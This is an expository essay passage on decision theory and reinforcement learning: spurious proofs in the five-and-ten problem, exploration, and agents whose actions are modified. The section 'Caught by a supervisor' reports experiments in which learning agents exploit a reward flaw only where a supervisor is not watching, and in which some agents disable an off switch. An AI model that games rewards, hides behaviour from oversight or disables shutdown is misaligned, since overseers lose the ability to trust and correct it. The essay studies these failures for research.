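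The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed with Aumann in a similar way, proving that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, Halpern (2016) traces their disagreement to how they interpret "if the player were to reach this turn". When Bob imagines that his turn has come, Aumann has him keep his beliefs about Ann's strategy, while Stalnaker lets him revise them. The choice resembles the one between setting an action from outside and conditioning on it, except that Bob is considering someone else's action. He can observe Ann's move but not set it, so he has good reason to treat it as evidence.

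### A slip between two reciprocators

In the prisoner's dilemma, staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a strategy called tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

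Two tit-for-tat players each get 3 points a round until one defects by mistake. Suppose Ann does. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while she copies his cooperation. In the round after that, she copies his defection while he copies her cooperation, and so on. Each then alternates between 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5 a round.

If slips continue, the next one may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection, with equal probability. A slip during mutual defection restarts the feud, as does one during mutual cooperation. In the long run, the pair spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it feuding and a quarter defecting:

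$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 = 2.25$$

Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally slip get the same average payoff as they would by tossing coins. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the equivalent formula, the average of the game's four payoffs. Rarer slips don't raise the long-run average, because they lengthen the bad phases as well as the good ones. If each player slips 1 percent of the time, each phase of mutual cooperation, alternating defection or mutual defection lasts about 50 rounds. If they slip a tenth as often, each phase lasts about 500.

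Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, repairs this by keeping track of each player's standing. Both players start in good standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards. A player who defects loses it, unless she was in good standing and the other player was not, in which case she was justified. The strategy is to cooperate except when a defection would be justified. If Ann slips in the first round, two contrite players continue like this:

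| Round | Ann | Bob | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Ann bad, Bob good |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Both good |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good |

After her mistake, Ann cooperates in round 2 while Bob defects and gets 5 points. She doesn't retaliate, because her mistake entitled him to defect. Over the two rounds, each gets 5 points instead of 6.

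Bob doesn't need to explain why Ann defected, because she would have lost the same standing, and he would have responded the same way, if she had done it deliberately. He therefore avoids the question that divided Selten and Binmore, at least as long as Ann makes up for her defections by cooperating afterward. If she keeps defecting, he defects too.

Sugden also showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if players occasionally slip, meaning that no other strategy can spread in a population where everyone uses it. Slips help with the proof, as they do in Selten's test, because they give every situation some chance of arising, so a strategy that responds badly in any of them does worse. Boerlijst and colleagues tested the strategy in simulations that started with a population of unconditional defectors and added random new strategies. With a payoff of 5.5 for defecting alone,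 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants. With a payoff of 3.5, 71 did. The simulations included slips in making moves but no errors in perceiving them, which favors contrite tit-for-tat because it can't handle errors in perception.

If Ann wrongly thinks Bob has defected without justification, she defects, he regards her as the offender, and they start to feud as tit-for-tat players do. The same happens if she defects by accident without noticing. She thinks she cooperated in round 1, so Bob's defection in round 2 looks unprovoked, and she retaliates in round 3. Contrition therefore works only if Ann adopts the malfunction hypothesis about her own action.

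A strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, recovers even from unnoticed slips. After Ann's slip, the players soon both defect, and because their moves then match, both return to cooperating. But Pavlov is easier to exploit. Someone who defects against it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, but gets most of it in the first round. Since the game might end after any round, defecting is slightly better, so Pavlov isn't evolutionarily stable with these payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues propose a variant, Prudent Pavlov, which uses a different rule for standing, and show that it is stable and recovers from both slips and misperceptions.

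## Agents that deviate on purpose

Slips can expose an agent's false beliefs as well as its bad strategies. If an agent is wrong about an action it never takes, nothing corrects the mistake. One remedy is to build slips in, so that the agent sometimes takes an action its reasoning did not select.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent's program compares the two options by searching for proofs, and the universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

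```
Agent:
    search for a while for a proof of some sentence of the form
        "if Agent = 5 then Universe = x, and
         if Agent = 10 then Universe = y"
    if the search finds one with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

Universe:
    return whatever Agent returns
```

The agent knows both programs, including its own. A standard trick called quining lets a program contain a description of its own text. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 isn't better.

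The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P, or of another sentence that ranks the $5 higher, and the agent takes the $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
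3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the two programs, and the agent's formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

(Because the search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

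Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating the second half of P as a forecast. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Read as a forecast, the first statement is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about what an untaken action would lead to, which persists because the agent doesn't take that action. Further thought won't correct it. Unlike Eve, who worried about a cosmic ray, this agent turns down the $10 without suspecting any fault in itself.

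Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both bills pay, shortest proofs first, and take the better bill. It would take the $10 here, because the non-spurious proof is very short, but it may go wrong in other cases. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) supposes that the universe runs a long calculation before paying the $10. A non-spurious proof has to follow that calculation, while a spurious one can ignore it, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

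Slepnev's main example is an agent that receives proofs from a helper program and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. He writes a helper that looks for a spurious proof in favour of the worse action, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one. The agent checks the proof, correctly finds it valid, and gets $5 instead of $10, so checking every argument doesn't protect an agent from whoever selects the arguments.

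The trouble comes from comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes agents that only need a proof that their action is good enough. Suppose an agent wants at least $7 and takes a bill only if it can prove that doing so will get it that much. If it took the $5 because of such a proof, it would have proved that $5 is at least $7, which a sound system (one that proves only truths) can't do. But someone has to set the threshold, and an agent that keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that something else is better has the same problem again. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works this way, with the $10 as its fallback.

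Instead of reasoning about itself ("if I take the $10"), the agent could consider what a trivial program that always takes the $10 would receive in its place. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that this gives the right answers when the payoff depends only on the action. But the aim was an agent that can recognise copies of itself by logical deduction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have run the agent's own program, and replacing the agent with a trivial program doesn't change the predictor's copy. The proposal amounts to setting the action from outside, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

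### Doubt about the hardware

An agent's doubt about its hardware often doesn't help in the five-and-ten problem, just as it didn't help at the fork in the path. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual difficulty within that 95 percent.

To see how, suppose that the other 5 percent consists of hardware faults in which the agent's hand grabs a bill at random, for an average of $7.50. Put "if the hardware works" in front of P and let the agent compare what its program might select. If the new sentence is provable, the agent expects

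$$\text{select 5: } 0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 7.5 = 5.125 \qquad \text{select 10: } 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 7.5 = 0.375$$

dollars. It selects the $5, which makes the sentence true, and Löb's theorem does the rest. More doubt only narrows the gap. At 50 percent the figures are $6.25 and $3.75, and the agent still selects the $5.

Like Eve, the agent could instead ask what to expect if its hand *takes* the $10. The resulting estimate is correct if a fault just makes the hand grab a bill at random, but not if the fault also causes other harm.

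### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed that an agent should falsify any proof that it won't do something by doing it. This is the "chicken rule", named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) applies this rule to an agent with an oracle, a device that correctly answers whether a given sentence is provable. The agent does the following.

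1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proved that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take it, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves this, and for the same reason it never proves that the agent does not take the $5. Proving that the agent does not take one bill is the same as proving that it takes the other, so the agent can't prove what it is going to do.

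Slepnev first wrote that a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10 would make the system inconsistent, but changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader's correction. If the agent has no oracle and searches only for a limited time, consistency is enough to rule out such a proof. The system can then prove that the agent takes the $10 by tracing its whole run, and this would contradict a proof that it doesn't. The agent's choice is still provable, but only by proofs longer than any it examines.

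The rule stops a sound system from proving spurious payoffs when the correct ones are provable. The universe's program shows directly that an agent that takes the $10 gets $10. If the system also proved that an agent that takes the $10 gets $0, it could conclude that the agent does not take the $10, since no agent gets both amounts. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so the system would be unsound. The same argument works in Newcomb's problem, where Slepnev's universe runs the agent's program once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The rule doesn't help when the system can't prove the correct payoff, and in that case Slepnev has the agent "break down and cry".

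An agent whose proof system is sound never actually deviates. It only needs to be built so that it would. Benson-Tilsen shows that search order can have the same effect for agents that check the possible payoffs of each action in a known order and keep the first one the system proves. Such an agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each action. If the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and ties go to the larger bill, the agent takes the $5 bill in two of the nine combinations of starting points. In both, it starts at $0 for the $10 bill and at either $5 or $10 for the $5 bill.

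The only search order that guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs are, begins with the highest possible payoff for every action. Any action that the agent could prove it won't take would then look as good as possible. Benson-Tilsen treats this as another form of playing chicken and concludes that, for agents of this type, only playing chicken guarantees winning.

### Ways round the rule

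The rule forbids proofs about the action itself, so a proof about something that accompanies the action might get around it. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. Brain scans may make it possible to prove that the agent will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose the $5. If it chose the $10, it would have pictured a 10 and not a 5, which contradicts what was proved. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that choosing the $10 pays $0. An accurate predictor's forecast could play the same role as the mental picture.

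This doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If choosing the $10 leads to a contradiction, the system can prove in one more step that the agent doesn't choose the $10, and the oracle will report it. An agent with a limited search is less safe, since it might find the spurious payoff just before its time runs out and miss the extra step. The more general complaint behind the example is that the rule removes one contradiction without explaining how an agent should imagine an action it won't take. That seems right to me, and changing the payoffs shows why it matters.

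Suppose that taking the $5 still pays $5, and that taking the $10 pays $10 unless the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, in which case taking it pays nothing. If the agent takes the $10, a sound system can't have proved that it doesn't, so taking the $10 would pay $10. The agent that plays chicken takes the $5 anyway. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, the system proves that it doesn't".

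1. Suppose that Q is provable. Then the system also proves that taking the $10 pays $0.
2. An agent that gets past step 1 of its program therefore compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
3. So the agent can take the $10 only at step 1, which requires a proof that it doesn't take the $10. That is what Q asserts.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent's conclusion that it would take the $10 only if its own system had proved something false is a malfunction hypothesis. The chicken rule was supposed to let the agent evaluate its alternatives properly, but the agent can imagine taking the $10 only as the result of a reasoning fault. (The troll bridge problem, discussed below, relies on the same kind of conclusion.) The example is artificial because the payoff depends on both what the agent does and what is provable about it. In the ordinary five-and-ten problem,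 the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so the reason it imagines for taking that bill makes no difference.

Benson-Tilsen also doubts the rule because it has the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because an agent that could edit its program might decide to delete the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in at least one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

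### Exploring at random

Epsilon-exploration requires the agent to actually deviate, by acting at random with a small probability, epsilon. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) examines how this affects agents that are uncertain about logic and mathematics as well as about the world.

His agents use logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a logical inductor as a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and keeps revising them. Each probability is treated as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the prices must not let any efficient trading strategy make unlimited profits at limited risk.

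This leaves largely open what would follow from a false statement. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would be true if the theorem were false, the mathematician would have talked about certain unusual elliptic curves. Once there was a proof, the strictly logical answer was that everything would be true, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor may well have sensible expectations before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. The same problem arises for an action that the agent won't take, because the statement that the agent takes it is also false.

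Garrabrant shows how an agent can go on taking the $5 forever in a repeated five-and-ten problem. The agent gets a utility of 0.5 from the $5 and 1 from the $10. It takes the $5 if its expected utility conditional on doing so is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking the $10, and these expectations are prices in a betting market. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent's utility will be about 0.5 if it takes the $5 and about 0 if it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The first bet was accurate, and the second is called off because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets in the next round, and nobody else has enough money to move the price.

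A reader suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability for each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not make the first trader lose money, because its bets on the $10 lose only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10. Doubt about the hardware has the same weakness, since believing that a fault might happen provides no evidence about what the $10 pays. Eisenstat also thought that a logical inductor would get this example right if it respected simple logical relations and was certain of whatever it had already proved. The link between the bill and the utility is easy to prove here, but Garrabrant's approach is meant for problems where such links are too hard to prove.

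Garrabrant makes the agent explore by adding two lines to the start of its program: if the market's probability that the agent takes the $5 is below epsilon, it takes the $5, and likewise for the $10. With epsilon at 1 percent, an agent that usually takes the $5 will still take the $10 about ten times in a thousand rounds. Each time, contracts that the trader sold for almost nothing pay out 1. The trader eventually runs out of money, the price rises to match what the $10 pays, and the agent changes its habit. In the long run it takes the $5 at most 1 percent of the time.

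Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could prove that it wasn't about to explore, it would again know what it was going to do, and spurious proofs would again be possible on that occasion. It might also conclude that taking the $10 yields $10 when it explores, and continue to expect $0 the rest of the time. Garrabrant's two lines prevent the agent from foreseeing whether it will explore, because an agent that becomes too sure of taking the $5 takes the $10 instead.

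The drawback of exploration is that the agent has to do things it believes are mistakes. If epsilon is one in a thousand and the agent makes a thousand decisions a day, it will make about one such mistake a day, and a single one might be disastrous. Swapping bills does little damage, but a physician who tries ten times the normal dose could kill the patient.

### Unpredictable acts and settled habits

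An agent that explores can take an action either because its reasoning selects it or because its exploration rule does. Other people may be able to predict the action in one case but not the other, even if the movement is the same.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But the interviewer will foresee routine theft and hire someone else.

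Suppose a guard's job pays 100 and the goods it could steal are worth 50. An honest guard that explores by sometimes stealing correctly finds that stealing brings in 150 and honesty 100, so it adopts stealing as its policy. Then it can't get hired and earns nothing. Exploring won't help, because an unpredictable honest act doesn't change the interviewer's opinion of what the guard usually does.

Garrabrant puts the same difficulty into a formula. The agent again chooses between the bills, but now the market's own probability that it will take the $5, written *P*(5), affects its utility:

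$$U = \frac{\text{bill taken} + 100 \times P(5)}{1000}$$

It gains a little by taking the $10 and much more by being the kind of agent that the market expects to take the $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does. With epsilon at 1 percent, the utilities are as follows.

| The agent's habit | *P*(5) | Utility when it takes the $5 | Utility when it takes the $10 |
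|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the $5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Taking the $10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 gets 0.104 when it does, over nine times the 0.011 that an agent that usually takes the $10 gets when it does. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so *P*(5) is the same whether or not it does. On the rare occasions when the first agent takes the $10, it gets 0.005 more than usual, so it learns to take the $10. After that, taking the $5 gets it 0.005 less than usual, so it has no reason to switch back.

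The agent was following evidential decision theory (EDT), which would normally favour one-boxing. Exploration makes it act like a CDT agent, because a random deviation breaks the link between the action and the prediction, much as setting the action from outside does. Someone who thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem can therefore accept the result. Garrabrant counts it as a failure and adds that such an agent would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. The agent's random defections don't coincide with predicted ones, so the agent does better by defecting. The opponent gradually comes to expect defection, but the agent doesn't connect this with its own actions.

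The difficulty had already come up in the discussion of Slepnev's post. A reader proposed proving things about an agent while assuming a small probability that a random chooser replaces it. Slepnev agreed that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor's copy of it were replaced together, but he thought that assumption was too strong. If they are replaced independently, a two-boxer whose replacement takes only one box will nearly always find it empty, because the predictor's copy will usually still have taken both.

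A stronger predictor could repair the first version of Garrabrant's problem. If it can foresee when the agent will explore, although the agent can't, then *P*(5) rises whenever the agent is about to take the $5 at random, and the agent learns that taking the $5 pays. (Garrabrant's post has the agent settle on the $10 at this point, apparently by a slip.)

His second obstacle remains even then. Suppose a random bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent knows the bit but the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent's payoff depends partly on how likely the predictor thinks it is that the agent would take the $5 *if the bit were 0*. The agent can't affect what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so it takes the $10 again. Leaving exploration aside, it gets 0.010 each time. An agent that took the $5 on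 a 0 and the $10 on a 1 would get 0.005 half the time and 0.110 the other half, which averages 0.0575.

Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player does better if her behaviour doesn't give away her cards, even though hiding a weak hand makes her worse off at the time. Before it learns the bit, the agent would like to commit to taking the $5 on a 0. An agent with ordinary probabilities could do this by going back to its initial beliefs and choosing a plan for both values of the bit. A logical inductor's beliefs don't let it go back to a starting point, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine the two approaches.

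## Learning agents whose chosen actions are replaced

Garrabrant's exploring agents faced one choice at a time, so a random action could lose them at most one round's payoff. Most learning agents make a series of choices, and the harm from a random action depends on where their earlier choices have put them. An agent that sometimes acts at random therefore has to decide how close to danger to go. Two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, lead agents to keep different distances from the edge in a textbook task called cliff walking.

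### Along the edge or round it

The task takes place on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest path runs just above the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17. One step in ten is random, as in epsilon-exploration. Since a random step is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5 percent chance of falling at each square.

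Both rules belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), each of which says how much reward it can expect in total if it takes action *a* in state *s*. Suppose it does so, receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. Q-learning then adjusts the estimate like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

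Here β sets the size of the adjustment and γ, the discount factor, says how much later rewards count (γ is 1 in cliff walking). Sarsa uses the action *a′* that the agent in fact takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Take the square on the edge that is five steps from the goal. For an agent that never slips again, going right from there is worth −5, and going up or left is worth −7, because each wastes two steps. Going down is worth −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for another walk from the start. Q-learning values the square by the best of these, −5. Sarsa sometimes uses one of the others, and over many visits its average is

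$$0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times \frac{-5-7-7-113}{4} = -7.8$$

Sarsa therefore rates this square 2.8 lower than Q-learning does. The ten squares along the edge carry similar penalties, which add up to more than 25, while the route along the top row is only 4 steps longer. So Sarsa learns a path through the upper part of the grid, and Q-learning learns the path along the edge. As long as both keep exploring, Q-learning collects less reward because it keeps falling off the edge.

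Q-learning uses the maximum, so it assumes that the agent will do what its reasoning selects, which is the second form of the self-correctness assumption. Van Damme's players made the same assumption about their own future moves. How much harm it does depends on whether the slips will stop. If the designer switches exploration off after training, the path along the edge is better, and if exploration fades gradually, both rules eventually learn that path. But if the random steps come from a worn motor, they will continue, and the agent should stay away from the cliff. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best route may be dangerous if the robot is still exploring.

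Even Sarsa's estimates leave out the chance that the current step will go wrong. Its estimate for "right" is the value of going right, which is higher than the value of trying to go right. On the cliff this doesn't affect the choice, because a random step is equally likely whichever direction the agent selects. The expected loss is therefore the same for every option, as the cost of the check-up was when Eve compared her decisions. The omission does affect the choice when some selections are more likely to go wrong than others.

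### From policy to executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the usual model of such tasks to cover any kind of replacement. The usual model, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent selects each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt add a function

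$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

for the probability that the agent executes *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. In an ordinary process this is just π(*a* | *s*). In cliff walking, if π is the policy without the random steps, it is

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = 0.9\,\pi(a \mid s) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The virtual policy, π, describes the agent's intended decisions, and the empirical policy describes its resulting behaviour. The function that determines the executed action takes the whole policy as input, so what happens in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. For instance, a supervisor might inspect the policy before allowing the agent to act. The model also covers faulty motors, damage the agent does to itself, and errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit smaller hardware.

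In an ordinary process, several ways of defining the best policy agree. Once something can modify the actions, they come apart.

| What the algorithm aims for | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| The most reward actually received | Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the best | Adapts fully |
| Correct values, if the best action comes next | Q-learning | Ignores them |
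| Correct values, if the next action comes from the virtual policy | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Correct values, given the next action executed | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later modifications but not to the current one |

Q-learning's target is the best policy for the unmodified process, whatever the modification is, because the equations that define the target contain the rewards and the transition probabilities but not *P*<sub>*A*</sub>. Langlois and Everitt also prove that the algorithm reaches this target with probability 1 if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same target under the same conditions if its policy also settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

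If a supervisor always blocks some action, epsilon-exploration no longer meets the condition that every action be executed. The agent can select the blocked action any number of times without learning what it does.

Empirical Sarsa has a similar guarantee only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, an action is replaced with a worse one only if the policy is certain to choose it. For example, suppose an agent can leave for a reward of 2, or wait for a reward of 1 and then face the same choice again, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If its policy is to wait for certain, waiting is replaced with an action that ends the task with a reward of −2. An agent that plans to leave should wait once first, since that gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rather than 2. An agent that plans to wait should leave now, since waiting gives only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Each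 plan makes the other look better, as in Death in Damascus, and mixing the two doesn't help because waiting still looks better than leaving.

### Caught by a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt's experiments are small, but they show how much the four algorithms' results can differ. In one task, the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task properly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the rewards, for 1 in the simulation or 3 in reality. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose, so that it explores both.

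| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. Ignoring discounting, the payoffs imply that an honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Q-learning gets caught nearly every time and never adjusts. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid reality because the supervisor will stop it there, but it doesn't learn that it could avoid being stopped by selecting a different action. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor is watching.

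Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the most desirable agents here, since they make the flaw in the rewards obvious. A supervisor has good reason to want an agent that ignores interventions, especially if the interventions will end after training. But ignoring changes to its actions is harmful when the agent can damage itself. In two older grid tasks, Q-learning left its off switch alone but also drank a bottle of whisky that would make many of its later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

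Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications as completely as Q-learning does, even though it learns about the policy it is following. This corrects an earlier explanation from the researchers who designed the two grid tasks. They had suggested that Sarsa adapts because it learns about its own policy, while Q-learning learns about a different one.

### What the agent writes down

Each of these algorithms records the action the agent executed. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer who wants Q-learning to avoid the whisky can have it record the action it selected instead. The randomness then becomes part of how the world responds to a selection, and Q-learning accounts for it like any other risk.

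On the cliff, this change makes Q-learning learn the safer path. When it records executed steps, every fall follows a step down, so its estimate for "right" along the edge stays high. When it records selected steps, some falls follow "right", which lowers that estimate. The resulting path is the same one Sarsa learns, because the random steps don't depend on what the agent selects. A designer can therefore choose which faults an agent will plan around by choosing whether it records the selected or the executed action for each fault.

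Recording the selected action makes the supervisor's behaviour a fixed feature of the world only if the replacement depends solely on what the policy prescribes in the present state. A supervisor who simulates the agent in other states may respond differently to two policies that select the same action in the present one.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph in which the decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the action, which may have been overridden. The agent has to decide before it knows whether its decision will be overridden. In general, it does worse if it ignores what it knows about how the overriding works. Q-learning on executed actions ignores this knowledge, so it suits a designer who doesn't want the agent to plan around the supervisor.

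### Planning for the worst replacement

The models so far specify how the fault behaves. In practice an engineer may know roughly how often a robot will fail to do what its controller selects, but not what it will do instead. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, assume the worst. With probability α, an adversary takes over and acts according to its own policy π̄, so the executed actions follow the mixture

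$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward against the most damaging π̄. In cliff walking with α at 10 percent, the adversary always steps down when it replaces an action at the edge. The agent's chance of passing ten edge squares without a fall is then about 35 percent, compared with 78 percent when the slips are random. From the top row, the adversary needs at least three downward steps to cause a fall, and the agent has a chance to climb back between them.

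Tessler and colleagues' second model fits robots whose movements vary continuously. The adversary always interferes, but only partly, and the robot executes (1 − α)*a* + α*ā*, where *a* is the agent's choice and *ā* the adversary's. They compare the first model to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

The two models differ in whether the agent ever needs to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove that in the first model the agent always has an optimal policy that selects one action in each state, assuming finitely many states and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the action. The adversary acts only when the agent doesn't, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice. In the second model, the agent sometimes has to randomise. For example, let both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, let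 α be one half, and let the reward be the square of the executed number. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent tosses a coin to pick 1 or −1, the adversary can't cancel both, and the expected reward is at least 0.25.

In 2019 experiments on simulated robots, agents trained in this way did better than ordinary ones in most tasks, even when nothing interfered with them. They did worse at balancing a pole. One explanation Tessler and colleagues offer is that a strong adversary makes balancing impossible, so the agent can't learn the task. They also acknowledge that their convergence proof does not apply to neural networks.

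Later work keeps the worst-case approach. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the first model, with an upper limit on how likely the adversary is to take control. In 2025, Nie, Fu and colleagues, in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replaced the probability with a limit ε on the size of the disturbance δ. Their agent learns values that satisfy

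$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(s', a'+\delta)\Big]$$

Like Sarsa's, these values take the current action as executed and allow for faults from the next step onwards. But unlike Empirical Sarsa, the agent also allows for a fault in the current action when it improves its policy, by assuming the worst disturbance to that action. Nie and colleagues prove that alternating these two steps eventually yields the best policy against the worst disturbance. Their practical versions use neural networks and only approximate that disturbance. They also include a weight for balancing robustness against performance when nothing goes wrong, since the two aims can conflict.

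*Neetyabhas* (2026) applies Tessler and colleagues' second model to public policy. The decision-maker is a government, and the fault is that some people don't follow its directives, for example by breaking a lockdown. α is the share of people who act against the directive. Treating them as an adversary is very pessimistic, because people who break a lockdown do so for their own reasons, not to do as much damage as possible.

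None of these agents reasons as Eve does. The limit on the fault is the same whatever the agent selects, so considering a good action never makes a fault look more likely. This is reasonable when the fault is a gust of wind or a loose joint, but it means the models don't cover an agent whose selections are themselves symptoms of damage.

### AIXI and the cliff

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by averaging over them. No computer could run it exactly. At each step *t* it performs an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and receives a percept *e*<sub>*t*</sub>, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*<sub>*t*</sub>. To plan as far as step *m*, it chooses

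$$\arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\Big)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

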